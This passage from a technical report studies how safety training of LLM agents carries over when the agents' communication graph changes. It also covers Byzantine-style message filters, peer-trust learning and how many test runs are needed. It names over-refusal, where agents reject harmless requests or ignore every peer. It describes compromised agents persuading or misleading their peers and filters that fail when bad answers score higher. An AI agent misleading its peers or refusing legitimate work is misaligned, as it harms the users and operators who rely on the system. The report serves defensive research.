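Rutherford and colleagues could try 5,000 random environments before choosing the best 1,000 because their simulator was fast. A developer training language models would probably have to estimate p from earlier training rollouts. Chance also matters more with language models, because a model can succeed half the time even when there is nothing new to learn.

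These results favor a fairly simple objective, which is to minimize average loss over a balanced mix of topologies. The developer would also spend extra rollouts on configurations where agents sometimes fail, and check the worst topologies in testing.

### What has to vary

If agents always train with the same number of rounds or the same voting rule, they can come to depend on it, just as they can come to depend on a graph that never changes. This table gives one possible design.

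| What varies | Values in training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graph family | Chain, star, tree, random | Different shapes seem to require different defenses |
| Number of agents | 3 to 6 | Larger networks can send an agent more messages |
| Density of random graphs | 20% to 80% of possible connections | Agents need practice with both few and many senders |
| Direction of edges | One-way or two-way | Two-way edges allow corrections, but also let a false claim return |
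| Rounds | 1 to 5 | A persistent attacker may succeed only after several rounds |
| Position of each trained agent | Shuffled every rollout | An agent shouldn't learn that someone else always checks its work |
| Compromised agents | None, one or two, anywhere, always fewer than half | With none, agents also practice trusting good messages |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote or one deciding agent | An agent shouldn't rely on others to outvote it |

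Even if most agents in a network are healthy, an agent may hear only from a compromised one, as can happen in a chain. Training with fewer than half of the agents compromised therefore still gives agents practice with inboxes that contain only bad messages.

Training on every possible graph quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If every edge is two-way and it doesn't matter which agent is in which position, four agents can form only 6 connected graphs: the chain, the star, the ring, the ring with one diagonal, the triangle with a tail and the complete graph. There are 112 on six agents, 11,117 on eight and about 11.7 million on ten. If edges can also be one-way, there are 199 on four agents and more than 1.5 million on six.

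Each further choice multiplies these numbers. With 112 graphs, six positions for one compromised agent, five possible numbers of rounds and two aggregation rules, there are up to 6,720 configurations. Eight rollouts of each would take up to 53,760 runs. The runs can also be slow. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that measuring one ten-agent system's resilience on a set of math problems can take up to a few hours.

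So training has to use a sample of topologies. Purely random graphs include too few chains and stars, so the developer can first choose a family, with equal probability, and then the number of agents and the exact graph. If rings and complete graphs are held out, the random generator has to discard any it produces by chance. When a coin flip decides each two-way edge, about 5% of four-agent graphs are rings.

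Training should include some random graphs in which an agent receives no messages. Monitors trained on fixed shapes did badly on sparse random graphs, possibly because some agents were isolated.

Including topologies from working systems could make the training mix more realistic. In *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected graphs that an existing method had designed for questions in several subjects, and used them to train a generator of starting graphs. They kept the agents' weights frozen, but a developer could use a similar collection to train the agents.

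### Why a new graph can look familiar

An agent sees only its instructions, the task and the messages in its inbox, not the whole graph. Training on a sample of graphs could therefore be enough if a new graph produces inboxes like those the agent has practiced on.

Let P_train(o) be the probability of inbox o in training, P_new(o) its probability in the new graph, and e(o) the chance that the agent responds unsafely to it. If no inbox is more than C times as common in the new graph as in training, then

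Σ P_new(o) e(o) ≤ C × Σ P_train(o) e(o)

Suppose an agent responds unsafely to 1% of its inboxes in training. If no kind of inbox is more than four times as common after rewiring (C = 4), the rate can rise to at most 4%. If the new graph produces an inbox that never occurred in training, C is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

A practical rule is to choose training graphs that cover the range of inboxes rather than the range of shapes. The hub of a seven-agent star reads six messages, as does every agent in a seven-agent complete graph, so training at the hub could prepare an agent for some of what it would read in the complete graph. But the two inboxes would still differ, because agents in the complete graph also read each other's work and are likely to repeat the same claims.

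*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) used a similar argument for agents that weren't language models. Sinha and colleagues trained one shared policy to contain epidemics and to spread rumors, both in simulation. They chose fairly large networks partly so that the policy would encounter many kinds of neighborhood, and it then worked on new topologies without retraining.

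Even covering every inbox in training doesn't guarantee that the system stays safe. Suppose each of ten healthy agents independently has a 5% chance of responding unsafely in a run. If each can send an email, at least one will respond unsafely in about 40% of runs. If the system's only output is a majority vote, unsafe outputs will be very rare. The agents behave the same way in both systems, but rewiring or a new voting rule can change how their errors combine.

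One agent's errors also end up in other agents' inboxes, which may make those inboxes less familiar than the graph alone would suggest.

### The price of generality

Agents trained on many graphs may do worse on a particular graph than agents that specialize in it. *Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing* (2024) tested packet-routing agents, again without language models, on 1,000 graphs. The agents could handle different graphs and adapt to changes without retraining, but they sometimes sent packets in loops, which made them perform worse than agents that specialized in one graph. Blocking certain actions reduced the problem.

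In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning* (2023), agents trained on random antenna layouts did about as well on regular hexagonal layouts as two other kinds of agent that had been trained on hexagonal ones. The test networks had up to 111 agents, compared with 57 in training. But the transfer wasn't impressive in every case, because a simple hand-written rule did nearly as well as some of the trained agents when the layout changed this much.

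Hagag and colleagues argue for safety measures designed for each architecture rather than universal ones, because agents in different topologies refuse harmful requests at different stages of the work. This is a reasonable alternative for an operator with two or three fixed topologies, who could train a small set of added weights for each and switch between them when rewiring. The operator can't do this if the system generates a new graph for every question or changes the graph during a run.

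### Errors that other agents hide

Varying the topology makes it harder to tell which agent deserves credit for a safe result. Suppose the final output is harmful only if all three agents in a chain fail, and each fails independently 20% of the time. One agent's mistake changes the outcome only when the other two also fail, which happens 4% of the time. If the only reward is for a safe final output, the agent still receives the full reward after 96% of its mistakes. When each agent's failure rate drops to 5%, that share rises to 99.75%.

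The obvious remedy is to score each agent's own messages as well as the final output, as Pan and colleagues did in *AdvEvo-MARL*. A developer could also estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Sinha and colleagues did this in their simulations. With language models, it might mean replacing one message with a safe one and rerunning the rest of the rollout, which takes a lot of compute but shows whether the original message affected the outcome.

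The graph itself can help to divide the credit. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward for the whole group becomes nearly insensitive to any single agent as the group grows. They give each agent a value that depends on rewards near it in the graph:

V = E[Σ_t Γ^(t+1) R^t], with Γ = γAD⁻¹

Here R^t lists the agents' rewards at time t, γ discounts later rewards, and A is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from each agent to itself. D contains the agents' in-degrees. At each step, the formula splits an agent's reward equally among the agents with edges into it, including the agent itself.

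In the chain 1→2→3, agents 2 and 3 each get half the credit for an immediate reward at agent 3. If the reward comes one step later, agent 2 gets half and agents 1 and 3 each get a quarter, before discounting. This method improved average reward by up to 11% in simulated firefighting and three network tasks.

This method requires a known graph that doesn't change during a run, which is no problem if the developer chose the graph for that rollout. But it gives little credit to distant agents, even though the first agent in a long chain may be the one that let the false claim in. It would therefore work better alongside a score for each agent's own messages.

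Topologies also differ in difficulty, which can distort the comparisons that training relies on. Suppose agents are safe in 70% of chain rollouts and 88% of complete-graph rollouts. If a group contains equal numbers of both, the average is 79%, so typical behavior gets a positive advantage in the complete graph and a negative one in the chain. Comparing rollouts only with others that have the same topology and attack avoids this.

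In *Graph-GRPO*, Cang and colleagues sample 16 graphs for each question and reward edges that appear more often in successful graphs, because they want to learn which connections help. A developer who wants to train the agents, rather than choose the connections, has to remove the effect of the connections on success.

### Cost, stability and refusals

In one round, a chain of n agents delivers n − 1 messages and a complete graph delivers n(n − 1). With eight agents, that is 7 and 56. If each message has 500 tokens, the agents in the complete graph read 28,000 tokens of messages per round, eight times as many as in the chain. The number of tokens written grows more slowly, because an agent can write one message and send it to everyone.

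A fixed token budget for training would therefore cover far fewer rollouts on dense graphs. One way to use fewer tokens is to give an agent an inbox of messages from earlier rollouts and train only its response. However, those messages become outdated as the other agents learn, a mismatch that Xie, Liu and colleagues measured in *TeamTR*.

Learning may also become unstable, since each agent's teammates and position keep changing. *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024), a study of robot manipulation, warns that added randomization can make reinforcement learning diverge, so it introduces the randomization gradually during training. A similar schedule for agents could begin with small chains and one compromised agent, then add other topology families, larger networks and more rounds. Training on the full mix should last long enough that the agents don't specialize in the easy cases.

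Agents can over-refuse by rejecting harmless requests from the user or by ignoring every message from a peer. An agent that ignores its peers can't be misled by compromised ones, but it also makes the network pointless. Some harmless training tasks should therefore give each agent a different piece of the information needed, so that the team can succeed only if agents use each other's messages.

### Learning which peers to trust

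Some skills may depend less on the graph than others. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies one candidate, judging peers by their track record. An agent that can do this doesn't need to know whether an unreliable peer is at the hub or at the end of a chain.

They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach the skill. Small models answered questions after reading two peers' answers to the same question and to five earlier ones. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. In one test, the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Accuracy usually changed little, so the models had mostly ignored the record. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on math problems fell from 73.0% to 5.4%.

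The researchers' solution has two stages. The model first reads only the peers' past answers and names the peer it judges most reliable, earning a reward of 1 if it is right. It then reads its own conclusion, the new question and the peers' new answers, and earns a separate reward for a correct final answer. Hiding the new question during the first stage prevents the model from choosing the peer whose current answer sounds best.

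In a harder test, three of four peers argued for wrong answers. Qwen3-4B trained with this method answered 90.0% of 90 general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 78.9% when trained without the record. But the model also reached 90.0% with the two-stage procedure and no training, so the gain on these questions came from the procedure. On difficult science questions, training raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%, but there were only 40 questions, so this is a difference of five answers.

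The method also beat the version without the record by 11 to 13 points with two, three and four peers. These comparisons test one effect of rewiring, a change in how many messages an agent receives. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the connections among the peers or study several agents using the method at once.

Trusting a peer's track record can also lower accuracy. When the reliable peer began giving wrong answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 65.6%. When all four peers were wrong on the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without the record and 35.0% with the two-stage method. Having the model work out its own answer first raised the two-stage score to 55.0%.

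Another difficulty is that after rewiring, an agent may have no record of its new neighbors. Topology-varied training could include both compromised agents that start attacking late and new peers with no history. Each agent should also answer alone before reading any messages.

### How to test the agents

The test needs a transfer matrix with eight rows. One row is for untrained agents and one is for agents trained alone. Five are for agents trained on only one topology (a chain, star, tree, ring or complete graph). The last is for agents trained on varied topologies, but never on a ring or a complete graph. Every training run should use the same model, attacks and number of rollouts.

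Training in the five single-topology rows should also vary the compromised agent's position. Otherwise, the topology-varied agents might do better only because they practiced with attackers in more positions. The agents trained alone show how much of the improvement comes from simply learning to refuse harmful requests.

Testing all the agents on the same five topologies would then show carryover in every direction. The ring and the complete graph are held-out families for the topology-varied agents, and the agents trained on those two are used for the denominators in the carryover calculation. A second set of tests with nine agents would cover a held-out size but would need its own specialists.

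All test topologies should use identical role instructions, the same number of rounds and a majority vote, and each agent should give its first answer independently. An odd number of agents prevents most ties. This setup is less realistic than a working system with specialized roles, but it helps isolate the graph's effect.

The tests should compromise the agent at each position in turn. If there are five agents with identical roles, a one-way chain has five distinct positions. A tree in which agents 4 and 5 report to agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 report to agent 1, has four. A star has two, and a ring and a complete graph have one each, since all their positions are equivalent. That makes 13 combinations of topology and position.

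Each combination needs measurements of both attack success and contagion, with the compromised agent left out of the contagion count. It also needs harmless tasks, including some that require information from peers. Good performance on harmless tasks can't replace a safety test. Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on 54% to 56% of harmless coding tasks in all three topologies, while its completion rate for harmful ones varied widely.

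### How many runs are enough?

Suppose topology-varied agents fail in 15% of runs on a held-out graph and specialists fail in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.10, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs. Distinguishing 15% from 5% would take about 140 runs, and distinguishing 12% from 10% would take more than 3,800.

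At 680 runs per cell, 13 combinations and eight rows require 70,720 runs. If five agents each write three messages per run, that is about a million messages, not counting harmless tasks. A developer who only needs an average over positions could spread 680 runs across all the positions in each topology, reducing the total to 27,200. This would miss a star topology that is safe on average but fails when the attacker controls the hub.

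Carryover itself would still be fairly uncertain. If untrained agents fail 30% of the time on the held-out graph, the carryover in this example is (30 − 15) / (30 − 10), or 0.75. With 680 runs per cell, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.59 to 0.91.

These calculations treat every run as independent, which isn't true if many runs use the same trained weights. Training again with a different random seed can produce safer or less safe agents. If m runs come from each seed and the runs have a correlation of r within a seed, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of

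1 + (m − 1)r

If the true failure rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (an r of about 0.01 here), 680 runs split across five seeds give about as much information as 290 independent runs. Split across 20 seeds, they give about as much as 510. Adding seeds takes a lot of compute because each one requires new training, but extra test runs can't fully replace extra seeds.

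Measuring the failure rate of the worst topology also requires a fresh set of runs, separate from those used to find it. If 20 topologies all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets 100 runs, the highest observed rate will typically be about 16% by chance. In their own tests, Rutherford and colleagues use one set of runs to find the environments where an agent does worst, then run it again in those environments to measure how badly it does.

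## Can the network be made safe whatever agents it connects?

An operator can also avoid relying on carryover by restricting which graphs the agents may use, or by adding a rule for handling messages that works on any graph meeting a stated condition. Neither requires changing the agents' weights, but message rules still depend on the agents being able to recognize a bad message.

### Discarding extreme values

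The idea behind these rules comes from older research on how computers can agree on a number when some of them may send arbitrary values. Each computer drops the F highest and F lowest numbers it receives and averages the rest. If at most F of its neighbors are bad, any number it keeps from a bad neighbor lies within the range of the numbers sent by honest ones.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried this on 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B in a complete graph. With two malicious agents added, the honest agents agreed on a number in 9 of 30 runs without the filter and in all 30 with it. On a dense but incomplete graph, the agents agreed in most runs without the filter, so it added little. The malicious agents pushed toward the ends of the range, which is what the filter removes, so a subtler attacker might do better.

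A suitable graph doesn't guarantee agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that only 41.6% of runs on complete graphs ended in valid agreement, even with no malicious agents. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious peers might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was honest.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to drop. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, get around this by having each agent score the answers it receives. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

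1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right).
2. It sends the answer to its neighbors.
3. It scores each neighbor's answer, ignoring any confidence the neighbor claims.
4. Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a maximum of F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, revises its own answer and scores it again.

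The agents then repeat steps 2 to 5. Suppose F is 1, and an agent rates its own answer 0.8 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It discards the answer it rated 0.2. If it had rated its own answer 0.1, it would discard nothing.

The method takes one model call per agent at the start and two per agent in each round. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven if they answered alone and voted.

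### Testing a graph by hand

Lee and colleagues' guarantees require that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbors and that the graph is (F+1)-robust. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside its group. This prevents the network from splitting into two groups that each filter out the other.

A graph has to be 2-robust to tolerate one bad neighbor. Suppose four agents form a chain, send messages in both directions, and are split into two groups, agents 1 and 2 and agents 3 and 4. The chain can be 2-robust only if at least one agent has two neighbors outside its own group. Agents 2 and 3 have one each and agents 1 and 4 have none, so the chain fails. If agents 2 and 3 discard each other's answers, nothing can pass between the two halves.

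In a complete graph of four agents, at least one of any two separate groups has two or fewer members. Each agent in that group has at least two neighbors outside it, so the graph passes.

| Four agents, two-way connections | Connections | Highest r | Bad neighbors tolerated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring with one diagonal | 5 | 2 | 1 |
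| Complete graph | 6 | 2 | 1 |

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that high connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement. In a network of the kind it uses, ten agents form two fully connected groups of five, and each agent also has one neighbor in the other group. Every agent has five neighbors, but only one outside its group, so the graph is only 1-robust.

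Lee and colleagues prove that, on a graph that passes, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. They also prove that filtering on such a graph leaves at least one agent whose messages can still reach all the others, either directly or through other agents.

These guarantees are weaker than the classical ones. The older filter for numbers provably leads to agreement if the graph is (2F+1)-robust. That condition is stricter because the older filter discards values from both ends. A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust, so it tolerates three bad agents under Lee and colleagues' condition but only one under the older condition.

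### What the experiments found

In most tests, Lee and colleagues used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one compromised agent. For the HMMT-25 math competition, they used four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three compromised agents. They compared their method with CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' self-reported confidence. The compromised agents always claimed full confidence. The table shows results for the complete graph.

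| Questions | Strong agents' accuracy, before → after messages | Honest majority correct, CP-WBFT | Honest majority correct, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% → 78% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| MATH-500 | 68% → 72% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| Five commonsense tests | 53% → 56% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% → 67% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% → 93% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The new method clearly did better, although the false confidence targeted the older method's main weakness. But messages didn't always help. On HMMT-25, the honest agents got every problem right before reading any messages, so a vote among their first answers would have been perfect. On MATH-500, discussion helped the weak agents improve from 42% to 55%.

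Accuracy was also similar on the other graphs, but those graphs were nearly complete. A seven-agent graph needs at least 18 of the 21 possible connections to be 4-robust, so the results don't show how the method would do on a chain or a star.

The limit on bad agents is also easier to exceed than it looks, because an honest agent that answers wrongly counts as bad. Suppose strong agents are right 80% of the time and weak ones 25%, roughly as on the 100 MATH problems. If their errors are independent, more than three of the seven agents are bad on about 40% of questions. The method may still work on those questions, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

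### Why the filter still needs trained agents

The guarantee concerns the scores agents give, not whether those scores are right. If three of the seven agents in a complete graph are compromised, each honest agent could discard the other three honest answers and keep all three bad ones. As long as the bad answers scored higher, this would satisfy both of Lee and colleagues' properties.

The compromised agents in their tests were fairly easy to catch, because they sent answers to unrelated questions. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter against a more persuasive attacker in a debate among four agents who all read each other's messages. That graph meets the condition for one bad agent, but the honest agents' accuracy was still only 36.8% with the filter, compared with 25.4% with no defense. Agents that Ju and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks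 scored 68.8%, almost the same as untrained agents with no attacker (68.9%).

The trained agents also held up against a different attack, scoring 68.1%. But Ju and colleagues trained and tested them in the same kind of debate, so this isn't evidence that the training carries over to another graph.

For safety, agents would also have to score something other than correctness, because accurate instructions for making a toxic gas could get a high score. An agent would need to recognize that the instructions are harmful, which is one of the things safety training teaches.

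Agents given Lee and colleagues' scoring prompt judge one answer to one question, whatever the graph. Training agents on this step might therefore carry over better than training them on whole discussions, where the graph determines what they read and when. Nobody appears to have tested this inference.

### Generating resilient graphs

*ResMAS* takes a different approach and designs the graph. Given a number of agents and a limit on connections, it looks for a graph that stays accurate when agents fail at random. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the system's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

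R = [1 / F(0)] × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

The researchers approximate this by testing six error rates from 0 to 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, 68%, 52%, 30% and finally 10%, resilience is about 0.68. Dividing by F(0) means that resilience measures how much of its original accuracy the system keeps, so even a system that is right only 10% of the time at every error rate has a perfect resilience of 1.

Measuring resilience directly is slow, so the researchers trained a graph neural network to predict it. The neural network learned from 7,936 examples of graphs, tasks and results, and was 86% accurate at predicting whether a system would answer a problem correctly. The researchers used its predictions as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write graphs.

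The second stage adapts each agent's prompt to the graph. The researchers ran the system on 32 practice questions and collected cases where neighbors had corrected an agent or misled it. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the agent's instructions using these cases and the neighbors' prompts. One agent's new instructions were to look for valid ideas from others but watch for misleading information.

*ResMAS* had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, number of agents and number of connections. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.002 to 0.091. For example, with 10 agents and 20 connections on math problems, it scored 0.807 and the runner-up scored 0.760. Removing either of its two stages lowered resilience in every case.

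The graph generator also beat other methods on code-writing problems, a task it hadn't trained on, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini as the agents. Moving a graph to new agents is close to the reverse of this report's question, which is about moving agents to a new graph. The prompts didn't have to transfer, because the researchers re-optimized them for each new task and model. They also tested only networks of 10, 15 and 20 agents, the sizes used in training.

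Random failures are a mild threat, because an agent that answers at random doesn't coordinate with others or argue for a particular lie. With ten agents and ten connections, *ResMAS* produced a graph where every agent had the same number of connections. If that graph was connected, it was a ring, which is only 1-robust, so the graph chosen for random failures would not meet Lee and colleagues' condition for even one compromised agent.

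### Blocking errors without blocking good ideas

A communication graph that stops errors from spreading can also stop corrections. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents. They took 500 questions that the system answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the final answer changed. They then did the reverse, giving one agent the right answer on 500 questions that the system got wrong.

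They repeated this on graphs ranging from complete to a chain. By their measures, errors spread up to 19% less in the chain than in the complete graph, but correct answers spread 10.5% more in the complete graph. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of connections.

Both measures give less weight to agents with many connections, so the unweighted differences between the chain and the complete graph were probably larger. The results also come from one model and one set of questions. Niu and colleagues point out that the study doesn't derive a boundary between graphs that keep errors from spreading and graphs that don't.

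Shen and colleagues recommend many connections around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. They built EIB-Learner, which designs a graph for each question by combining estimates of how errors would spread in a chain and how good ideas would spread in a complete graph. With GPT-4o agents, it averaged 91.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for *G-Designer*. When the researchers attacked one agent's prompt, its accuracy fell by 1.24%, compared with up to 11.8% for simple graphs such as chains and trees.

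This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' condition, which favors dense graphs, but Shen and colleagues' agents had no filter, so every extra connection could carry an error into an agent's answer. With a filter, extra connections also give an agent more good answers to fall back on. The best density therefore depends on how well the agents judge messages, and safety training could change it.

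Designing the graph doesn't necessarily remove the need for safety training to carry over. EIB-Learner can choose a new graph for every question, so hardened agents would have to stay safe on graphs they may never have trained on.

### What a fixed graph gives up

An operator who keeps one tested graph doesn't need safety training to carry over to others. Keeping one graph is probably the best choice for a system that does the same job every day with the same agents, but it is a poor fit for one that adds helpers as it works or reroutes messages when an agent fails. As the earlier rankings show, the graph that is safest against one type of harm can be the least safe against another.

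A fixed limit on bad agents is even harder to maintain when agents belong to different owners. Yang and colleagues argue that guarantees based on the share of malicious agents are incomplete unless the system has rules for admission and identity. For example, the complete graph of seven agents tolerates three bad ones. If an attacker who controls three agents adds a fourth, the graph has eight agents but is still only 4-robust, which is too low to guarantee safety against four bad agents.

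The number of bad agents can also change without a new agent joining the network. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical methods assume this number is fixed and known, while attacks on language-model agents can spread from one agent to the next.

Trained agents carry whatever resistance they have into any network, including one that nobody planned. But training doesn't prove that they will resist a new attack or stay resistant in a new graph, and test results cover only the attacks and graphs that the testers tried.

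### Certifying agents for a family of graphs

The two approaches could be combined by certifying trained agents for a stated family of graphs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for single agents. Each part of their system has a contract that guarantees a property with some probability if certain assumptions hold. Outside the certified conditions, the guarantees lapse, and the system restricts the agent's plan or hands control to a human. The paper lists the extension to several agents as an open problem.

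An agent's contract might cover inboxes of up to six messages, with no more than three from compromised agents. Suppose testing shows that, under those conditions, each healthy agent responds unsafely in at most 0.1% of turns. If four healthy agents take five turns each, the chance that any of them responds unsafely is at most 20 × 0.1%, or 2%. This calculation covers only the first failure, because an agent that fails may then send bad messages itself, and the other agents' inboxes may no longer meet the contract's conditions.

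Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent test turns without a failure. Those turns have to resemble what the agent will face in use, and an attacker can look for cases that the tests missed. Training agents on varied topologies could prepare them for the whole family of topologies, but certifying their failure rate would still depend on the tests.

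The individual contracts must also together imply the operator's safety goal for the whole system. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this a formal requirement for certifying a system. A rule that every message must be harmless would not meet this requirement if two harmless messages could be combined into something dangerous.

After a rewiring, the operator would check whether the new graph belongs to the certified family. A program can test the robustness of a seven-agent network by comparing all 966 pairs of groups, but a 20-agent network has about 1.7 billion pairs. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that testing robustness is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large graph. The operator could instead choose from a list of graphs checked in advance, or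 use a design whose robustness is already known.

Ju and colleagues tested the filter and the training only separately, and their experiment would be a good starting point for testing the two together. A follow-up could give trained agents the filter and move them between several 2-robust graphs, then to a chain. If the agents stayed safe on the 2-robust graphs but not on the chain, an operator would have some reason to allow rewiring within the certified family and to block other changes.
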